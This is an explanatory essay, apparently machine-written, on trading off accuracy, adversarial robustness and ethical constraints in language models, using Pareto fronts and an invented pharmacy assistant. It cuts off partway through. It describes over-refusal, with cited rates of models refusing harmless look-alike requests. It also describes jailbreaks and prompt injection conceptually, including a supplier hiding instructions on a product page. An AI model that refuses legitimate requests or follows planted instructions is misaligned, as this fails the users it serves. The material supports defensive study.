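# Balancing accuracy, adversarial robustness and ethical constraints in language models with multi-objective optimisation

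## What is being balanced and the ideas the balance rests on

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies use these models to answer customers, summarise documents and write software. They want the models to do this work correctly, resist manipulation and stay within ethical limits, but improving one of these can worsen another. Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics for problems in which several quantities matter, usually no solution is best on all of them, and someone has to choose among the solutions. Investors use it to weigh return against risk, and engineers use it to weigh a vehicle's performance against its fuel consumption.

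### From raw text to a deployed assistant

A model's training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed it billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when its predictions are wrong. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which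 had gone through the later stages, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Developers call those later stages post-training, which Lambert divides into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-word training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of questions with good answers. Preference fine-tuning teaches the model which of several answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model for results that a program can check, as in mathematics or code. Post-training once took a small share of the computing. Lambert estimates that it took about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reports that the share has been growing since.

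The main form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank the model's own. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Then they used rankings of outputs on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like an answer. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

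The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect. But they did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, and they got worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing some of the original pre-training back in.

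The recipe's reward is a single number, so it does not show how raters weighed helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also reflects the judgement of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to "human values" in general. Lambert adds that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and that training goes wrong when it optimises the reward too hard.

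Customers usually use a system built around models rather than a model alone. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. That software may include a filter, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs and can block or redirect them. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that attackers can defeat filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Developers therefore combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does limited damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

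### An illustrative case: the pharmacy assistant

The company that deploys a system is often not the one that trained the model. The following example of this, including all its figures, is invented.

A pharmacy chain licenses a general-purpose model from a large developer. It fine-tunes the model on its leaflets and on answers its pharmacists have written, connects it to the stock list and customers' prescription records, and filters its inputs and outputs. Customers ask whether two medicines can be taken together, what to do about a missed dose, or whether an order is ready. The chain wants the assistant to answer correctly, resist manipulation, keep each customer's records private, and serve customers who write in halting English as well as it serves those who write like doctors. The developer did the pre-training, which the chain cannot repeat, so the chain can only fine-tune the model,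 adjust it, filter its inputs and outputs, and decide which version goes live.

### The three aims

Task accuracy is the share of legitimate tasks that the system does correctly. For the pharmacy, it might be the share of real customer questions whose answers a panel of pharmacists marks as right. Helpfulness is how far an answer serves the user's legitimate purpose, and people or another model usually score it. An accurate answer may not be very helpful if it comes after six paragraphs of warnings.

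The second aim is robustness, which is how well the system keeps its intended behaviour under adversarial inputs. These are inputs written to make the model do what its operator forbids. A jailbreak is an adversarial input from the user that draws out forbidden content. A prompt injection is an adversarial instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and classes jailbreaks under "direct" prompt injection.) The two differ in who attacks and who is harmed. A pharmacy customer who tries to talk the assistant out of the prescription rules is attempting a jailbreak. If a supplier plants an instruction in its product page so that the assistant recommends the supplier's brand, the customer is the victim and may never know. The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden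 behaviour. It means little unless the tester states who the attacker was and how hard they tried.

Ethical constraints are the third aim, and they cover at least harmful content, unfair treatment and privacy. Harmful content includes answers that help somebody misuse a medicine. Unfair treatment can be unintentional. For example, the International AI Safety Report notes that performance tends to decline in languages other than English. On privacy, NIST reports that certain models reveal personal information such as email addresses at rates above 8%. It also reports that databases connected to a model can leak, a risk that applies to the pharmacy's prescription records.

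Robustness and ethics overlap, because a successful attack often makes the model breach an ethical constraint. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act on a user's behalf, states that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a pharmacy assistant that nobody could manipulate might still give worse advice to customers who write in Polish.

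Accidental and adversarial failures also need to be measured differently. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that engineers can estimate accidental failures from a large sample of ordinary use, because such failures stay fairly stable over time. But an attacker who can produce the input that causes a failure can trigger it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a million times. An average over ordinary users therefore estimates the assistant's accidental error rate reasonably well but is a poor measure of robustness, which depends on the worst case.

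Some critics doubt that jailbreaks deserve this much attention, because a manipulated model's output is often too naive to be of practical use to a wrongdoer. Qi and colleagues reply that guardrails are worth protecting in themselves, and that working on them now helps prepare for more capable models, whose misuse would do more damage. Their reply has become stronger since 2024. According to the International AI Safety Report, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

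### What "safety" refers to

Different communities use "safety" to mean adversarial robustness, adherence to ethical constraints, or both. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience to deliberate attack. By these definitions, a medical system can be secure against data breaches but unsafe because it is biased. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report does not make this distinction and includes the prevention of malicious use in safety.

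Funders and companies differ as much over what counts as safety. Qi and colleagues report that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defence against adversaries, while some machine-learning researchers list such research under safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, places harmful content, bias and hallucination (the fabrication of facts) under safety, which therefore includes part of task accuracy. The survey of agentic AI adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions but still groups safety with robustness, on the ground that the two share defences.

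The confusion can have practical consequences. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules with attacks in mind, and policymakers who read the word narrowly and leave attacks out. Below, "robustness" refers only to the second aim and "ethical constraints" only to the third. "Safety" remains in set phrases such as "safety training" and in the names of tests, where the context has to show which aim it covers.

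### Objectives, constraints and the Pareto front

An objective is a measured quantity that the designer wants as high, or as low, as possible. A constraint, or limit, is a bound that the system must meet however well it does otherwise. In symbols, with *x* for a system, the designer wants to

maximise *f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₘ(*x*), subject to *g*₁(*x*) ≤ *c*₁, …, *g*ₖ(*x*) ≤ *c*ₖ,

where each *f* is an objective, each *g* a quantity under a limit, and each *c* the limit. If lower is better, as with the attack success rate, the designer flips the sign or subtracts from 100%. The same quantity can play either part. The pharmacy may try to push harmful answers as low as it can, or may fix a maximum rate and then stop. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) builds its training method on the mixed form, with one primary objective to maximise and a lower bound on each of the others.

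With several objectives "better" needs a definition. System *x* Pareto-dominates system *y* if *fᵢ*(*x*) ≥ *fᵢ*(*y*) for every objective and *fⱼ*(*x*) > *fⱼ*(*y*) for at least one, i.e., *x* is nowhere worse and somewhere better. The Pareto front is the set of available systems that no other available system dominates. Suppose the pharmacy has four candidate versions of its assistant:

| Candidate (invented) | Task accuracy | Attack success rate |
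|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 12% |
| C | 86% | 15% |
| D | 78% | 3% |

B dominates C because it answers more questions correctly and fewer attacks on it succeed, so on these two measures the pharmacy has no reason to deploy C. A, B and D form the front. Going from A to B lowers accuracy by 4 points and the attack success rate by 18, or 4.5 points for each point of accuracy lost. Going from B to D lowers accuracy by 12 points and the attack success rate by 9, or only 0.75 points for each point of accuracy lost. Whether that second step is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong answer and a successful attack each do to the pharmacy and its customers, which the table does not show.

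The pharmacy chain can choose a system by setting a limit on the attack success rate. If it allows at most 15%, B, C and D qualify, and B is the most accurate of them. If it allows at most 5%, only D qualifies, and the chain must accept 78% accuracy or find a better system.

Dominance also depends on what the designer chooses to measure. Suppose B's accuracy is 11 points lower for customers who write in a language other than English, while C's is only 2 points lower. Once that gap counts as a third objective, B no longer dominates C, and C joins the front. A system that does better on an ethical aim can still look inferior if nobody measures that aim. The front can also change when new systems are developed. A version with 92% accuracy and an 8% attack success rate would dominate B on the original two measures, and much research on training methods aims to produce such systems.

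Even a complete front doesn't settle which point to choose, and different users may choose differently. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model to supply any point on the front, because helpfulness, harmlessness and humour trade off against one another and people want different mixtures. The pharmacy might want one point for the public and another for its own pharmacists.

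### Why one score hides the choice

A fifth candidate that refuses every request would be perfectly robust, because no attack on it would succeed, but it would be useless. It would still be on the Pareto front, because none of the other four has an attack success rate of zero. Averaging the objectives doesn't solve this problem. If the score is the mean of task accuracy and the share of attacks resisted, the refusing model scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50, and so does a model that answers every customer correctly but fails against every attack. A manager who saw only the score could not tell them apart. B and D score 89 and 87.5, close enough to look interchangeable, although D gets more than twice as many customer questions wrong.

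Real systems show a milder form of the same fault when they refuse legitimate requests, which is why testers measure over-refusal separately. Any single score depends on someone deciding how much one aim is worth relative to another, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* starts from the premise that there is no natural formula for making that decision. Vassilev (2025) goes further in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a NIST presentation, saying that it is impossible to maximise all the attributes of trustworthy AI simultaneously. His first example is accuracy against adversarial robustness, and he concludes that organisations must set priorities for each system and use. He asserts this conflict in his slides without measuring it, so the pharmacy would do well to check how far it holds for its own assistant.

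That check comes first because some conflicts are only apparent. The pharmacy's team then turns its requirements into objectives and limits and decides how to measure each of them. Next, it trains the assistant on several objectives together and against attackers. After training, the team can still shift the balance without starting over. Finally, it sets up the filters and chooses the operating point, which is the combination of accuracy, robustness, refusals and cost at which the assistant goes live. At each step, the team also has to judge how well the published tests support the method it plans to use.

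## Where the objectives conflict and where they only seem to

Suppose the pharmacy chain's most accurate candidate system is also the easiest to manipulate. The conflict is real if no possible system could improve on accuracy or robustness without doing worse on the other, and the team then has to decide how much of each to give up. But a better system may be possible, and the team may have missed it because its training method was crude or it had too little data. In that case, the team should look for the better system before giving up any accuracy or robustness.

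Experiments can disprove a conflict between two objectives more easily than they can prove one. If a single system improves on both measures, the conflict was an artefact of earlier methods, but even after a hundred failed attempts, the next one could succeed. Proving that a conflict is real therefore requires an argument that covers every possible system, and such arguments rest on assumptions. One of the earliest comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign pictures to categories.

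### A conflict that more data cannot remove

Changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier confidently wrong. Developers defend against this with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on pictures containing the most damaging changes an attack algorithm finds. By 2018 several teams had noticed that classifiers trained this way did worse on ordinary pictures. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task in which any classifier must lose accuracy on ordinary inputs to become robust.

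In this task, a classifier must predict a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from a list of numerical features. The first feature is strongly predictive. It equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. The other *d* features are weak. Each comes from a bell curve with a mean of *ηy* and a standard deviation of 1, where *η* is small, so each is almost useless alone, but their average can predict the label well. With *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign more than 99% of the time. If *p* = 0.95, a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by using the weak features.

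The attacker may shift every feature by a small amount *ε*, which must be at least 2*η* (0.06 in this example). That is too little to disguise the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1. But it moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so that their average now points to the wrong label as reliably as it used to point to the right one. The theorem states that any classifier with a standard accuracy (its accuracy without an attacker) of at least 1 − *δ* has a robust accuracy (its accuracy under this attack) of at most

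*p*/(1 − *p*) · *δ*.

For *p* = 0.95, the fraction is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy (*δ* = 0.01) therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. Tsipras and colleagues give the same two figures.

The bound follows from counting. In 10,000 cases, the strong feature is wrong in 500, and in those cases it conflicts with the weak ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of those 500 conflicts, or 20%. When the attacker flips the weak features, they conflict with the strong feature in the 9,500 cases where it is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the earlier ones, so it follows the strong feature in at most 20% of them, which gives at most 1,900 correct answers, or 19% of the total. In the remaining 500 cases, all the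 features now point to the wrong label, and a classifier that made all 100 of its original mistakes on the conflicts gets every one of these cases wrong.

More data would not help, because even the most accurate classifier possible for this task relies on the weak features. A classifier that ignores them scores 95% with or without the attacker, so giving up only four points of standard accuracy can raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%. Ordinary training does not find this compromise: Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a common type of linear classifier, it produces more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces *p* (95% here) on both.

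### What changes with free text

The theorem depends on a limit to what the attacker can do, and Tsipras and colleagues note that the right limit varies by domain. For images, a small bound on the change to each pixel is reasonable. Someone attacking a language model can write anything, at any length and over several turns, so there is no obvious *ε*. Small edits to a text, unlike slight changes in an image's brightness, can also change the correct answer, as when 5 mg becomes 50 mg in a question to a pharmacy assistant. Nor does a written answer have a single right label, since it can be correct but unhelpful, or helpful but harmful. For these reasons, the 19% figure can't be used to predict how a language model will perform.

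The mechanism may still carry over. Part of a system's accuracy can come from cues that are usually reliable but easy to fake. For example, the pharmacy's assistant might give fuller answers to people who write like doctors. Most of them may well be doctors, but anyone can imitate the vocabulary. A verified staff login is harder to fake, and if the assistant can use that instead, the chain may lose very little accuracy by ignoring the vocabulary.

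### Two parts of robust error, and the effect of extra data

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's robust error, its error rate under attack, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but wrong with one, because those inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where its answer changes. If a classifier gets 8 of 100 pictures wrong and slight changes by an attacker would make it get another 30 wrong, its robust error is the sum, 38%.

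Their training method, TRADES, penalises the two parts separately. It minimises the average, over the training data, of

φ(*f*(*X*)*Y*) + max φ(*f*(*X*)*f*(*X′*)/λ).

Here *f*(*X*) is the classifier's score for the input *X*, and the sign of the score is its answer. *Y* is the correct label, and the maximum covers every altered input *X′* the attacker can produce. The function φ is a penalty that is high when the number inside it is negative. The left-hand term therefore penalises wrong answers, and the right-hand term penalises answers that change when the attacker alters the input. Increasing λ shifts the balance from robustness towards standard accuracy. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. It also reached a robust accuracy of about 57% against attackers with full access to the classifier, compared with no more than about 47% for a group of earlier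 defences.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs between 0 and 1, divided into narrow stripes whose labels alternate. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can push any input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures. The conflict comes from the definition of robustness, because the attacker's push also changes the true label and a "robust" classifier has to keep its original answer, which is wrong for the altered input. A test of the pharmacy's assistant would create a similar conflict if it required the same answer for 5 mg and 50 mg.

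*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) points out that people classify real adversarial pictures both accurately and robustly, because the alterations are designed to be too small to notice. The task itself therefore contains no conflict between accuracy and robustness. The paper proposes that the loss of accuracy comes from having too little data, and uses a small example to show how correct extra data can make a model worse.

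Suppose a model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of three features. The true weights of the first two features are 1 and 0. The training data so far determine only the third weight, and the model uses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0. The developer then adds a correct example in which the first two features are both 1 and the third is 0. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is ½ and ½. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second away from its own. The model's overall error rises if, in later use, the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

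Adversarial training adds many examples of this kind. Raghunathan and colleagues study a remedy called robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled data. An ordinary model labels this data, and the robust model is trained to match those labels. For linear models and noiseless data, they prove that this improves robustness without reducing standard accuracy. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images, and robust self-training had lower standard and robust error than plain adversarial training at every training set size. Because the comparison was with adversarial training, it does not show that robust self-training eliminated the loss in standard accuracy.

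The experimental results are mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they were plentiful. So even for image classifiers, a result about the effect of more data is specific to the set-up tested.

### The safety tax

The best-documented case in language models is the safety tax, the general ability that a model loses through safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues measured it in *Safety Tax* (2025) for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct. Its safety training consisted of five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed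 piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain pairs them with long chains of reasoning. Accuracy is the average score on three mathematics and science tests. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
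| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by 22.6 points and the rate of harmful answers by 43.7 points. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but the resulting model reasoned worse than the one it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left about half of the harmful answers. None of the four models dominates another, so all four lie on the Pareto front of this table, which makes the trade-off look real.

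Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model gave less consistent results. DirectRefusal lowered the harmful score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 50.7% to 6.3%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 55.56% to 40.40%. SafeChain lowered that model's accuracy by only one point but left its harmful score at 42.1%. LIMO-32B got worse on both measures with SafeChain: its accuracy fell from 49.49% to 41.41%, and its harmful score rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

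Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments support this only for safety training without reasoning examples, which could have preserved the skill. The InstructGPT team had removed much of its "alignment tax" by mixing in earlier training data. The harmful questions were also plain requests, so the scores measure ethical constraints and are weak evidence of robustness to jailbreaks. Reasoning accuracy is also not the same as task accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models made up facts more often than other models, which would matter more to a pharmacy than a lower score in competition mathematics.

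Later work tested whether reasoning itself makes models less safe. Released models usually differ in many ways at once, but Qwen3 models let the user switch written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used this switch at four model sizes. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose at every size, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model, from 31.7% to 40.8% and from 16.4% to 18.9% in the next two, and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. Model size made a bigger difference than reasoning did. The largest model with reasoning on gave fewer unsafe answers than the two smallest with it off.

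Training on reasoning examples does not always trade safety for reasoning ability. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) looked for cases where training on harmless reasoning examples made a model less safe while its reasoning held steady or improved. It found none in its extra checks, which covered another set of training examples, two other model families and a larger Qwen model. On one test, a Gemma model's share of harmful answers fell from 12.67% to 5.00%, while its mathematics got worse.

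### Two attempts to remove the tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspect that the damage comes from the style of the safety examples. Other models or people usually write these examples, so training on them pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. In distribution-grounded refinement, the model first rewrites each example in its own words. The developers replace rewrites that ramble or comment on the instructions with the originals, then train as usual.

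For s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%. The share of safe answers on three tests was 38.3% before any safety training, 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones. In another experiment, with 600 training examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples went from none to all. This is good evidence that much of the accuracy loss came from the training data.

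In the 32B model, the rewriting partly restored reasoning accuracy, from 47.0% to 60.1%, against 68.4% before safety training, but it reduced safe answers on a jailbreak test from 91.6% to 82.0%. Xie and colleagues also found heavy over-refusal after training on the original DirectRefusal examples. The 7B model complied with only 49.8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 100%. That comparison did not include the rewritten examples. They did not try the method with reinforcement learning, and they ran most of their experiments on the 7B model.

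SAVeR², from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changes the training algorithm instead. At each step, training computes one direction in which to move the weights for safety, *g*ₛ, and another for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two point in partly opposite directions (their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative), the algorithm replaces the safety direction with

*g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩/‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ.

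The correction removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. For example, if the reasoning direction is *g*ᵣ = (1, 0) and the safety direction is *g*ₛ = (−1, 2), their inner product is −1 and the corrected safety direction is (0, 2). The method also trains on safety, reasoning and harmless examples together, and rewards the model separately for safe reasoning, harmless content, consistency and usefulness.

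On a 7B model, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while the average over mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only slightly, from 65.50 to 64.82. Within that second average, the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. False refusals also rose, from 4.67% of harmless prompts to 22.33%. Sun and colleagues say that their correction effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their proof covers only the first-order effect of each small step on the reasoning objective used in training, so it does not guarantee that every skill is preserved or that false refusals stay low. Without the correction, the model scored only 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, so the rest of the recipe accounted for most of the preserved performance. They also trained a 671B model, but its main results cover one safety test and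 one general knowledge test, with nothing on mathematics or code.

The two studies suggest that the tax depends heavily on the set-up. Both include training on STAR-1, another set of safety examples. After this training, Xie and colleagues' 7B model lost 17 points of average reasoning accuracy, while the 7B model in Sun and colleagues' comparison lost 4 points of general ability. The models and tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a spread would be hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between safety and reasoning.

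### A theorem on refusal and usefulness

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, published in May 2026, Chen, Liu and Cao argue on theoretical grounds that some conflict remains however good the training is. They ask what it would take for a model's refusals to depend only on the harmful meaning of a request. They assume that, within some region of harmful inputs, the model interprets the harmful aim correctly, and that small changes to an input affect this interpretation only in certain directions.

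The theorem also assumes that the relevant functions inside the model are real-analytic on a connected region around those inputs. The values of such a function on any small patch determine its values throughout the region. For example, a real-analytic function on the number line that equals 0 everywhere between 0 and 1 must also equal 0 between 2 and 3, so it cannot equal *x* there. The theorem applies the same reasoning to the parts of the network that process both harmful and harmless requests. Ideal refusal requires these parts to compute one function on the harmful inputs, and useful answers require them to compute some function on harmless inputs in the same region. No setting of the weights can satisfy both requirements exactly unless the two functions are the same throughout the region.

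The theorem applies only to exact solutions, which limits it a good deal. A polynomial, which is real-analytic, can stay within 0.001 of 0 on the first stretch and within 0.001 of *x* on the second. Chen and colleagues accept that a practical defence may not need perfection and leave the trade-offs of an approximate solution to future work. They think it likely that the two required functions differ, but they do not prove it for every actual model. The smoothness assumption can also fail across the points where a network switches between internal modes. Since the theorem concerns a single set of weights, it does not rule out a separate filter that refuses some requests and leaves the model's other answers unchanged. Unlike the bound for image classifiers, which gave a number for its artificial task, this theorem does not provide an estimate of how much usefulness a developer would have to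 give up.

### Conflicts over fairness and access

Accuracy can conflict with fairness between groups when the system lacks information that would tell the groups apart. Suppose a brand name refers to medicine A for 90% of the pharmacy's customers, and to medicine B for the 10% who bought theirs abroad. If a message contains only the brand name, the most accurate policy is always to assume A, which gives 90% accuracy overall but is wrong for everyone in the minority. If the assistant chooses between A and B at random, both groups get the right medicine half the time, and overall accuracy falls to 50%. More training can't improve this trade-off, because the messages are identical. But the assistant can serve both groups correctly by asking one extra question about where the customer bought the medicine.

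Other gaps between groups come from the training data. If the assistant does worse in Polish because the pharmacists wrote few Polish examples, the chain can add more and check whether accuracy in English holds. If it can pay for only 1,000 new examples, each one in Polish means one fewer in English. That conflict is real under this year's budget, but a larger budget would remove it. The chain could also close the gap by making the English answers worse, so it should track each group's accuracy as well as the difference between them. Where a real trade-off remains, developers can train several models that balance the objectives differently, for instance with the evolutionary methods described later under training for several objectives.

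Robustness can conflict with fair access when a defence reacts to wording. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets may ask, in blunt and broken English, how many are dangerous. Someone planning harm could send the same sentence. A filter that receives only the sentence cannot block one without blocking the other. The system can avoid this conflict by getting more information, for example through a follow-up question, or by giving a reply that is safe for both, such as the number of a poisons helpline.

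Such a defence can burden some customers much more than others. Suppose 8,000 of the chain's 10,000 legitimate customers write fluent English, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them (80 people) and 10% of the other 2,000 (200 people). The overall rate is only 2.8%, but customers who are less fluent are ten times as likely to be blocked. Security staff who ask about attacks to prevent them can also be wrongly blocked more often than other users.

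Some of this over-refusal is avoidable. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training, false refusals fell from 47.67% to 22.33%, while the average safety score on two tests fell from 98.99 to 96.05. Xie and colleagues trained a model on the full R1-ACT dataset, which teaches it to judge whether a request is harmful before answering, and it complied with 81.2% of harmless look-alikes. When they trained it on only ten examples from that dataset, all harmful, it complied with 43.8%. Both results suggest that the models had learned to refuse based on wording alone because little in their training discouraged it. The averages do not show which customers would benefit, so the pharmacy would need to measure refusals separately for each group.

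### Telling a real conflict from an artefact

Before the team interprets a difference between two systems, it should repeat the test to see how far the scores vary by chance. AIME 2024, one of the mathematics tests used above, has only 30 questions, so a single extra mistake lowers the score by 3.3 points. If the difference persists, these observations help to explain it:

| Observation | What it points to |
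|---|---|
| Another system is better on one objective and no worse on the rest | An artefact: the first system was not on the front |
| The loss shrinks when the team adds data or rewrites the examples | An artefact of the data, at least in part |
| The loss differs widely between training methods that reach similar safety | An artefact of the method |
| Two aims improve together while a third, such as over-refusal, gets worse | A conflict that has moved to another objective |
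| The loss persists across unrelated methods, more data and larger models | Probably a real conflict, though a new method could still remove it |
| Two people send identical inputs but need different answers | A real conflict until the system gets more information |
| A theorem rules out a better system, and its assumptions hold for this one | A real conflict, whose size still needs measuring |

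## Turning requirements into objectives and limits

Once the pharmacy's team knows which conflicts are real, it has to decide what it is willing to give up. It can trade some requirements against each other. For example, an answer that takes a second longer may be worth the wait if it is more often right. For other requirements, no gain elsewhere would make up for a failure. The team should sort its requirements into these two groups before it compares any systems, because how it sorts them can change which system comes out best.

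### Sorting the pharmacy's requirements

One test is whether the chain would accept more of a failure in return for a large enough improvement in something else. If its managers can say how much improvement would be enough, the requirement is an objective. They can do this easily for slow answers, but not for letting one customer read another's prescriptions, which makes that requirement a limit. The law protects those records, the chain cannot undo a disclosure, and the customer whose records leak gains nothing from the faster answers that others enjoy.

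The team might sort its requirements as follows, with invented figures:

| Requirement | How the team states it |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Objective, with a floor of 85% |
| Short, clear answers | Objective |
| Cost of each conversation | Objective |
| Resistance to attack | Limit: attack success rate of at most 15%, for a stated attacker |
| Harmful answers | Limit: at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Equal service | Limit: accuracy in other languages at most 5 points below English |
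| Over-refusal | Limit: at most 3% of legitimate requests |
| Privacy of prescription records | Rule built into the software |

These limits change the choice among the pharmacy's four original candidates. A fails the limit on attacks, D fails the floor on accuracy, and B fails the equal-service limit because of its 11-point gap between languages. That leaves C, even though B dominated it on the original two measures. C must still meet the limits on harm and over-refusal.

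The team can meet the privacy requirement without trading it off against the others. If the software gives the model only the logged-in customer's records, the model cannot reveal anybody else's, whatever an attacker writes. The team should handle a requirement this way whenever ordinary software can guarantee it. Ordinary software cannot rule out harmful answers, because nobody can list them all in advance.

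A limit must also specify what it applies to. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* defines one common kind as a bound on a long-run average. If *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t*, for example 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, a system meets the limit *d* if the expected value of

(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T)/*T*

stays at or below *d* as the number of steps *T* grows. An average like this allows failures to cluster. The pharmacy's assistant would meet its limit of 1 in 1,000 even if all the harmful answers went to one tenth of its customers, who would then receive them at a rate of 1 in 100. If that is unacceptable, the team needs a separate limit for each group.

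### Limits or weights for ethical requirements

The main argument for limits is that a weight lets gains for some people offset harm to others. Suppose the pharmacy scores each system by its accuracy minus ten times its rate of harmful answers. An update raises accuracy by 3 percentage points and the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.3%. The score rises by 3 − 10 × 0.2 = 1 point, so the team adopts the update. Over 10,000 conversations, 300 more customers get a correct answer and 20 more get a harmful one. Those 20 customers gain nothing from the correct answers given to others.

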